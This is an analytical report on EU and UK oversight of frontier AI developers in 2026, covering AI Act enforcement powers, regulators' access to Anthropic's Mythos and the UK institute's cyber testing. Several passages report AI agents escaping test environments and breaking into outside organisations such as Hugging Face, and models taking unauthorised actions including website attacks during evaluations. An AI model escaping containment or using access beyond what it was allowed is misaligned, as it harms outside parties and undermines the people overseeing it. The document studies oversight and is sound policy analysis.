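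Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its provider from these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. This later deadline matters little at the frontier, because developers there replace their models every few months.

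The compute threshold applies wherever the chips are located. Even if the training runs in Texas, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. But the Commission largely has to rely on the provider's own report of how much compute it used.

The Commission's powers become stronger in steps:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
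- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access through an API or other technical means, which can include the source code.
- Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

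The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model or, according to the law firm article on Mondaq, for ignoring a request for information. Legally, it can therefore do much more than query a public model. According to the same article, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. European officials would still need American consent to search an office in San Francisco.

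### Models that have not reached the European market

The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. If a developer trains a model in California, lets only its own engineers use it and never offers it in Europe, it has not placed the model on the EU market, so the Act does not cover that internal deployment. California's frontier AI law, by contrast, deals with internal use directly.

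The Act is less clear about models that a company uses only internally. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer and the Commission could therefore disagree about whether the duties apply to a model with systemic risk that is used only internally.

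Events in 2026 made this a practical dispute. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

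Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it can enforce the Act from testing onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, agree with the parliamentarians that the Act does not cover testing.

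The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the planned investigations, who said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this reading, the Commission would punish the provider for poor precautions without having to regulate the experiment itself.

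The Commission's case may depend heavily on which model escaped. The Next Web reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, the company's flagship at the time. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, an exclusion for testing before release would not apply. The Commission's case is weaker for a prototype that no European customer could use, and weakest for a model that the developer never intends to sell. No court has ruled on any of these situations.

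### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much power the European market gives the Commission, and how little a smaller country would have with the same law. Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion a year, 20% of it from the EU. Half of its revenue remains after the direct costs of serving customers, and complying with a new set of AI rules costs €200 million a year. A second country accounts for 0.5% of the provider's turnover and, like the EU, threatens fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

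| Invented figures | EU | Smaller country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turnover | 20% | 0.5% |
| Annual revenue there | €8 billion | €200 million |
| Annual earnings lost by leaving | €4 billion | €100 million |
| Maximum fine | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |
| Annual cost of complying with separate rules | €200 million | €200 million |

Complying with EU rules costs the provider much less than leaving the EU market. Even the maximum fine is less than a third of what the provider earns there in a year, so it would pay the fine rather than leave.

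The fine alone may not make the provider comply, though. If the provider thinks it has less than a one-in-six chance of receiving the maximum fine, its expected fine is below the €200 million cost of compliance, so breaking the rules is cheaper. The power to restrict models gives it a stronger reason to comply, because a one-in-ten chance of losing the European market for a year has an expected cost of €400 million, twice the cost of compliance.

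The smaller country can set the same maximum fine, but the provider would leave rather than pay twelve years of local earnings. The country could then collect only from assets on its territory. If its rules differ from everyone else's, the provider would leave even without a fine, because compliance would cost twice what it earns there. At these assumed costs, compliance is worthwhile only if the country supplies at least 1% of the provider's turnover.

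If the smaller country copies the EU's rules, the provider would stay, because it has already done most of the work to comply in the EU and meeting the same rules again might cost only €5 million. This is one reason to expect other countries to copy EU rules into their own law, which is called the de jure Brussels effect. A small country could also pass no law and hope that the provider applies European safety practices everywhere, but it would then have no legal right to question the provider.

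These numbers probably overstate the EU's power somewhat. The Commission would be more likely to restrict one model than to expel a provider, and customers could move to the provider's older models. A developer short of computing power could also sell customers elsewhere the capacity it had used for Europeans. But a provider that leaves gives its rivals a large market and may struggle to return.

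### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drew up a Code of Practice to help providers of general-purpose models comply, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the Code to show that it meets its legal duties. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Those that sign commit, among other things, to giving the AI Office a report on each model's risks and to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

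The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission says that most providers with systemic-risk duties have signed. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, but that figure does not show how many frontier developers accept the safety rules.

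Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta stayed in the European market, and in July 2026 it said it would develop labelling tools and work with the AI Office to keep compliance "practical, interoperable and genuinely useful", as quoted in Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Its refusal therefore shows that a large company can reject a voluntary European instrument with few immediate consequences, but Meta is still bound by the Act and has to prove its compliance in some other way.

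The signatures are only modest evidence of a Brussels effect. Several signatories had published safety policies before the Code existed, and some of its requirements resemble what they already did. To show that the EU changed their conduct, one would need to find a test, security measure or delay that they adopted because of the Act and also applied to customers elsewhere. Axios reports that OpenAI publishes summaries of its training data to comply with the Act. Anyone can read them, so this is a small de facto effect, though readers can learn little from them about whether a model is safe.

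### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, which cannot be right because Borak (2026) had reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, wrote about the AI Act on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the error.

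More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten developers of the most advanced models got questions on safety, and about 20 companies got questions on copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts, and how companies monitor models after release.

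Arab48 reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. In under seven weeks, the AI Office had received answers from most or all of the companies it wrote to, although many build their models on other continents. The Commission has not published the answers, so outsiders can't judge how much it learned.

The Commission also did not always learn about incidents from the developers. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the public found out, according to a Reuters report on Euronext. In November, Virkkunen said that the companies had sent incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. If so, a legal duty to report cannot bring every incident to the Commission's attention,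 and a home regulator that relied on company reports would have the same problem.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escapes, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The office asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

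In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. Four months after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission had asked many questions but had not announced a fine or restricted a model under the general-purpose chapter. The Hugging Face attack happened before the Commission had those powers. It had also always planned to begin gently, and its officials describe technical talks with providers as their "first tool of choice".

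### Who reads the answers

Reports differ on how many people the AI Office employs. An AFP report in The New Indian Express gives a figure of around 125. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office has more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She said that over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, where most people have technical backgrounds.

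Both totals include people who do other work, such as promoting the use of AI in Europe. The size of the safety unit is a better guide to how many people can examine a frontier model, though lawyers elsewhere in the office also supervise providers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit.

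The Commission is trying to depend less on what companies tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building secure test environments where it can examine models itself. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could give it some of the inside information a home regulator gets from being nearby. But in practice the companies still control its access to unreleased models, and Commission experts waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos.

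Pour Demain and other groups made a similar point in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should learn to verify claims about matters such as compute use and test results. Verification would matter even if every company answered honestly, because a company may have tested its model badly.

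### Withheld products and threats of tariffs

Some companies have delayed or withheld products in the EU because of its rules. Google launched its chatbot Bard in most of the world in May 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, after questions from the Irish data protection authority. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, blaming competition rules, and brought them to European iPhones in April 2025. Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 denied companies based in the EU the right to use the models' image-processing versions.

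These cases weaken the claim that companies will always accept European terms. They also show that AI products can be divisible, because a company can change a launch date or a licence without retraining the model. But Google and Apple launched their products in the EU within a year, and most of the decisions concerned data protection or competition law. None of the three companies was responding to the Commission's powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models, because those powers did not yet exist. The cases are better evidence that European rules delay products than that they drive developers away.

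American trade policy is a different kind of obstacle, because it can hurt the regulator's own economy. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations burden American companies. That August, he threatened to restrict exports of American chips to such countries. In December, the US Trade Representative named European companies that might face retaliation, including Mistral and the software company SAP. The same month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former internal market commissioner, from entering the United States.

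The Commission has continued to punish American companies under other digital laws, despite Washington's threats. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. According to etailment, Google later changed how it displays search results to avoid favouring its own services. But the general-purpose chapter of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, compared with 10% under the Digital Markets Act.

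It is hard to know whether the threats have softened the AI Act. The EU did delay the high-risk rules, but European companies had also asked for more time, and the delay did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. If American pressure works, it may do so less visibly, by making officials slower to open a case or more willing to accept a weak answer. A provider that expects this will estimate a lower chance of a fine, and the worked example shows how sensitive its decision could be to that estimate.

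The planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic will test this more directly. Bloomberg warns that they could increase tensions with Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. His position has weakened since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU hopes this will make a global agreement on AI easier to reach, and Virkkunen is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

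## The European Union's wait for access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. It judged the model too good at finding security flaws for general release and gave it to about 50 organisations it had chosen. EU officials wanted to test the model that spring, before the AI Office had any power to question developers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was not among the chosen organisations and waited about five months for a Mythos model to test.

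### Anthropic's choice of partners

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers can exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic. The others are the bank JPMorganChase, the nonprofit Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and large American technology and security companies such as Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. Anthropic did not name the other 40 or so participants.

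European authorities knew little about the model. Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI had learned something about how Mythos worked but had not been able to test it. ENISA would not say whether it was in contact with the company. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model and published its results.

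On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. A Financial Times source cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* said the new countries included France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Sweden. Anthropic was therefore willing to share Mythos with organisations in at least seven EU states while the EU's agency was still waiting.

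ENISA was a poor fit for the selection rule because it advises governments and coordinates their work, but does not maintain software that 100 million people depend on. Anthropic said it would give priority to "safety testers" in later rounds, which would suit a public agency better.

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to stop attackers from misusing such a model while still letting defenders use it. That reason applied to everyone, and Anthropic did not publicly give one for leaving out EU authorities in particular.

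### The negotiations

The European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on Mythos on 6 May. LaCasse writes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee that her office had talked with Anthropic but had not obtained access. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, was less worried. He said companies were already successfully repairing their software with less sophisticated models.

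By 11 May, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said none of those meetings had covered access to the company's models, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI offers EU access to its new GPT-5.5-Cyber cybersecurity model* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with other reports that the EU had been pressing for access since April. Quartz (2026) quotes Regnier as saying the talks were at a "different stage" from those with OpenAI. Also in May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, asking for ENISA to get access.

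Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. Over the following weekend, the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

ENISA still could not use the model. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the EU first had to set up a sufficiently secure way of using it. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited a source close to the talks who said that agreeing on such a framework was now the priority. A stolen login to Mythos could give an attacker a powerful tool, so Anthropic had good reason to care who at ENISA could use the model and on which machines.

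The EU had its own security concern. The Financial Times reported, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, that the two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. If an agency uses a model on an American company's servers to examine its own network, the requests and answers could amount to a list of that network's weak points.

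On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to organisations that already had the Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). ENISA had an invitation but no access. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5. After the department withdrew the order, the Commission said on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and that it would intensify the talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

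Anthropic attended the committee's next hearing, on 14 July, but sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, instead of Sarah Heck, the head of public policy whom the committee had invited. Greenberg said the company was working with the US government on a lasting framework that would make access more predictable for customers and governments. Members were unimpressed, and the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak told Politico, "It's clear from this hearing Anthropic doesn't care about Europe," according to White in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

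On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. But Anthropic had by then produced a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA would not get, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said that Britain's institute had not received it either.

### Why the AI Act did not settle the matter

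Until 2 August, the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it could only ask Anthropic for access. Regnier said in May that once its enforcement powers began, the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed".

It was unclear whether the Act covered Mythos. Laura Caroli, who helped draft it, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the European market. The Decoder replied that some internal use can also bring a model under the Act.

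The law firm CMS had little doubt that Mythos was powerful enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules, but it was unsure whether the EU had any authority over it. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* suggested that Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for research and testing before a model reaches the market. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thought Glasswing probably did not count as such testing. This seems debatable, because the partners were using Mythos to find flaws in software that people depend on every day, and had found more than 10,000 serious ones.

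Anthropic's case for staying outside the Act weakened in June. Placing a model on the market does not require a public sale, so once organisations in seven EU countries had Mythos, the Commission could argue that the Act applied. Anthropic also began selling Fable 5 that month. From 2 August, the Commission could have demanded access to Fable 5 and learned much about Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model.

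The Commission has not said that it used or threatened to use this power. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. Anthropic made its offer two months before the enforcement powers began, but ENISA got access more than five weeks after they began. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the offer, or the two sides may have needed that long to agree on terms.

### What ENISA and the AI Office each needed

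ENISA and the AI Office had different reasons to want the model. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, explains the difference in a footnote. Testing a model for cyber resilience shows whether it is suitable for a particular security task. An evaluation under the AI Act assesses the risks the model creates and how well its provider has reduced them. The Commission says the two kinds of testing require different skills and resources.

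ENISA needed a version of Mythos that would not keep refusing cybersecurity tasks, and an isolated place to run the tests. It could then give the model a copy of the software that hospitals or power companies use, see which flaws the model found, check whether its repairs worked and warn the operators. ENISA could do this without knowing how Anthropic trained the model or what its managers knew about the risks.

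The AI Office would need to judge Anthropic's conduct as well as the model. It would want to test the version customers use, with the safeguards on, and compare it with a version without them. It would also need the company's risk assessment, internal test results and incident reports. The Act allows a company to sell a model with dangerous abilities if it has properly assessed and reduced the risks, so even if ENISA found that Mythos could break into a well-defended network, this would not prove that Anthropic had broken the law.

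The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless presents ENISA's access as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work, under Article 55. But that article lists providers' duties, while the Commission's power to evaluate a model comes from Article 92. ENISA's results could still give the AI Office a reason to open its own evaluation. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so it is unclear how much the results would reveal about the safeguards other users encounter.

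The Commission plans to keep cybersecurity testing separate from the model evaluations that support compliance with the Act. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to open a secure platform for the cybersecurity tests at the end of 2026. A different body, due in 2027, will evaluate the models.

### OpenAI's offer

On 7 May, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, as a limited preview (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Four days later, the company said it planned to offer the AI Office both this model and the ordinary GPT-5.5 (Newman and Figueiredo, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*, 2026). George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company was also contacting member states and wanted to help protect Europe's institutions and utilities.

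OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco and answer to the same government. In May, the EU had no more legal power over one than the other, yet OpenAI offered EU bodies a restricted model within days and Anthropic took about eight weeks. Company choice is the better explanation for the difference, since location can't account for it.

A lack of European expertise does not explain the wait well either. The Decoder argues that Europe had no counterpart with the technical standing of Britain's institute, and blames slow hiring and rigid pay at the AI Office. But *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber before it received Mythos. ENISA then received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. OpenAI evidently thought the agency capable enough to use both of its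 models.

The companies' models and interests did differ. GPT-5.5 was already widely available, so OpenAI had less to protect. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* infers from British tests that OpenAI's model could protect European institutions as well as Mythos could, but the risks of sharing the two models may still have differed. OpenAI could also win European customers by helping when its rival did not.

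The US order affected Anthropic's timetable too. The table divides the wait into four periods, which together last about 22 weeks. The last period may be a few days too long, because the Commission announced ENISA's access on 10 September without saying when it had begun.

| Period in 2026 | Approximate length | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Early April to 31 May | 8 weeks | Anthropic had not offered access |
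| 31 May to 12 June | 2 weeks | No agreement on secure use |
| 12 to 30 June | 2½ weeks | US order against foreign access |
| 30 June to 10 September | 10 weeks | Continued talks, and uncertainty over Washington's position on foreign partners |

The order accounts for only two and a half of the 22 weeks. Business Standard reports that foreign institutions' access stayed "in limbo" after Washington eased the restrictions, so Washington may also have caused some of the delay in the last ten weeks. If it caused all of that delay, it would be responsible for about 13 weeks in total. The other nine or so passed before the order, while Anthropic was deciding whether to make an offer and then negotiating its terms.

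Geography explains the EU's weak position better than it explains the gap between the two companies. In both cases, an American company decided whether a European agency could test its model, and in June the American government could override that decision. The Commission complains in its Action Plan that access to frontier models often depends on "non-transparent, foreign-led processes". It accepts that a developer may have good safety reasons to restrict a model, but objects that developers don't explain how they choose who gets access.

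The Commission's main answer is a set of guidelines, due by the end of 2026, on which European organisations should get access to such models and under what security conditions. The guidelines are also meant to include a plan for what the EU should do if a company or foreign government withdraws access. They won't create new duties for developers, so Anthropic could still refuse access. If it agreed, the guidelines might save time because the two sides would not have to work out the security arrangements again.

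### What five months cost

Epoch AI found that the leading AI model changed about every seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. If that pace continued, the lead would have changed about three times during ENISA's 22-week wait. The EU did receive a newer model than it first asked for. When the Commission confirmed access, Mythos 5 was 13 weeks old, long enough for the lead to change about twice, and OpenAI's Astra was one week old.

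This is a rough measure of the delay, because a new leading model may be only slightly better than the last, and the best model overall may not be the best at cyberattacks. But a regulator that negotiates for five months over access to each model will usually test one that its developer or a rival has already surpassed. A standing agreement covering a developer's future models would avoid most of the delay. ENISA does not seem to have one with Anthropic, since its access to Mythos 5 did not extend to 5.1.

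A superseded model can still be worth testing. The flaws Mythos 5 finds in a hospital's software remain dangerous until someone repairs them, even if a newer model could find more. Testing Mythos 5 also gives ENISA a baseline for judging later versions, and its staff can reuse the methods they develop. But the tests can't show whether the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 work, or what it can do that Mythos 5 can't.

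Older models also indicate what attackers may soon have. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. For a cybersecurity agency, the time defenders have to prepare may be a better measure of the delay than changes at the top of a ranking. If the prediction was right, ENISA had missed between a quarter and just over half of that time by 10 September, 100 days after Anthropic made it.

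## Britain's AI Security Institute and testing by consent

Britain's AI Security Institute published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview while EU officials were still asking for the model, although Britain had no more legal power over Anthropic than the EU did. The institute, a government research body, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and cannot demand a model or block a release. Its experience in 2026 shows that a government can learn a lot through expertise and good relations with foreign companies, but that the companies' own government can easily interfere.

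### Why developers cooperate

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". He announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November, where developers agreed to voluntary testing before release.

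Some companies seem to have been slow to keep that promise. In 2024 a House of Commons committee raised concerns about Politico reports that the institute had been unable to get some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. It is hard to tell how much this has improved. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access, as Google DeepMind had done for its Gemini 3 model. AI minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Westminster Brief reports that in May a minister told Parliament the institute had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, but this engagement may not have included testing the models.

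The institute has about £66 million a year, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. Its American counterpart has about an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. By 2025 the institute had hired more than 100 technical staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with attracting top technical talent even though it pays less than companies do.

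The most direct benefit to a developer is free testing by the institute's staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. The developer can also cite the results, which outsiders are more likely to believe than its own. Meserole (2026), head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, cited the institute's evaluation of GPT-5.5 in testimony to the US Congress.

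The institute's lack of legal power probably makes companies more willing to cooperate. A developer can show the institute an unfinished model or a weak safeguard without giving evidence to a body that could fine it. If the developer disagrees with the findings, it can release the model anyway.

### What the institute found in 2026

In April the institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step network attack. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. In May a later version completed it in six of ten.

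Ten attempts are too few to show how much the model had improved. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives an 18% chance that two equally good versions would differ by at least this much in the later version's favour. But the April result was worrying by itself, because attackers can try again. With a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success.

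The British government used the April findings within days, telling business leaders in its *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (15 April 2026) that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than other models. Later that month, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners.

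The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. On 1 December it published results from its hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Both Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help. Both models carried out original security research on their own, which the institute had not seen before.

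Zero Energy had no human defenders, and an alert security team might have stopped the models. The institute also tested them without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. But it called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can do more than it observed.

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. Once a model passes the hardest test available, a regulator that relies on testing cannot tell how much more dangerous the next model is, even if it gets early access to that model.

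The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without anyone's consent. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a developer withholds a closed model, the institute may therefore be able to study similar abilities in an open one about half a year later. By then attackers can have those abilities too, and testing the open model will reveal nothing about the closed model's safeguards.

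### Whether the tests changed anything

The evidence that the institute has changed safeguards is stronger than the evidence that it has changed releases. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described repairs they had made after tests by the institute and its American counterpart. OpenAI said it had fixed its products or retrained its classifiers in response to some of the institute's reports. Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards because the testers had found a type of jailbreak. These are the companies' own accounts, but companies have little reason to invent faults in their products.

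Less is public about the 2026 models. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had used its early access to Mythos and Fable to identify risks in advance, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister did not name any change Anthropic made as a result. Anthropic itself decided to keep Mythos from the public, and OpenAI itself classified Astra's cyber capabilities as "critical".

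IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying the institute had tested Astra "only last week". OpenAI released Astra that same week, so it would have had a few days at most to act on the results. The spokesperson may have been speaking imprecisely, and the tests may have begun earlier. No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of the institute's findings.

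### The models withheld in September

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute. IT Pro, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had never before excluded the institute from pre-release testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to give more partners access.

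Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express. He also wrote that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That is a reasonable point about capabilities, because the institute had just tested Astra, but those tests cannot show whether Anthropic's safeguards work.

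In August the institute had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions during its evaluations, including attacks on websites. There is no evidence that this report influenced Anthropic's decision. But a tester that needs a company's consent has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is holding back. Members of Parliament were having trouble even meeting the institute. In a 7 September letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee's July request for a meeting was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

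On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior American official, according to the Greek news site Enikos. The official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first and that this was its policy for "every new frontier model". An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

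Anthropic and de Zoete have therefore both confirmed that the institute did not receive Mythos 5.1, but the evidence for the White House request comes from three unnamed people. Their accounts agree, and the American official defended the policy, so the report is probably right. It is less certain that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* gives the request as the reason, but the published accounts do not give the date of the request. The official's description of the policy also seems inconsistent with the institute's early access to Astra, unless American testers had already finished testing that model.

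Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Once those models were on sale, the institute could query them like any other customer, but it would have missed the chance to find faults before the public did and might not have received versions without safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was not on public sale, so the institute could not test it.

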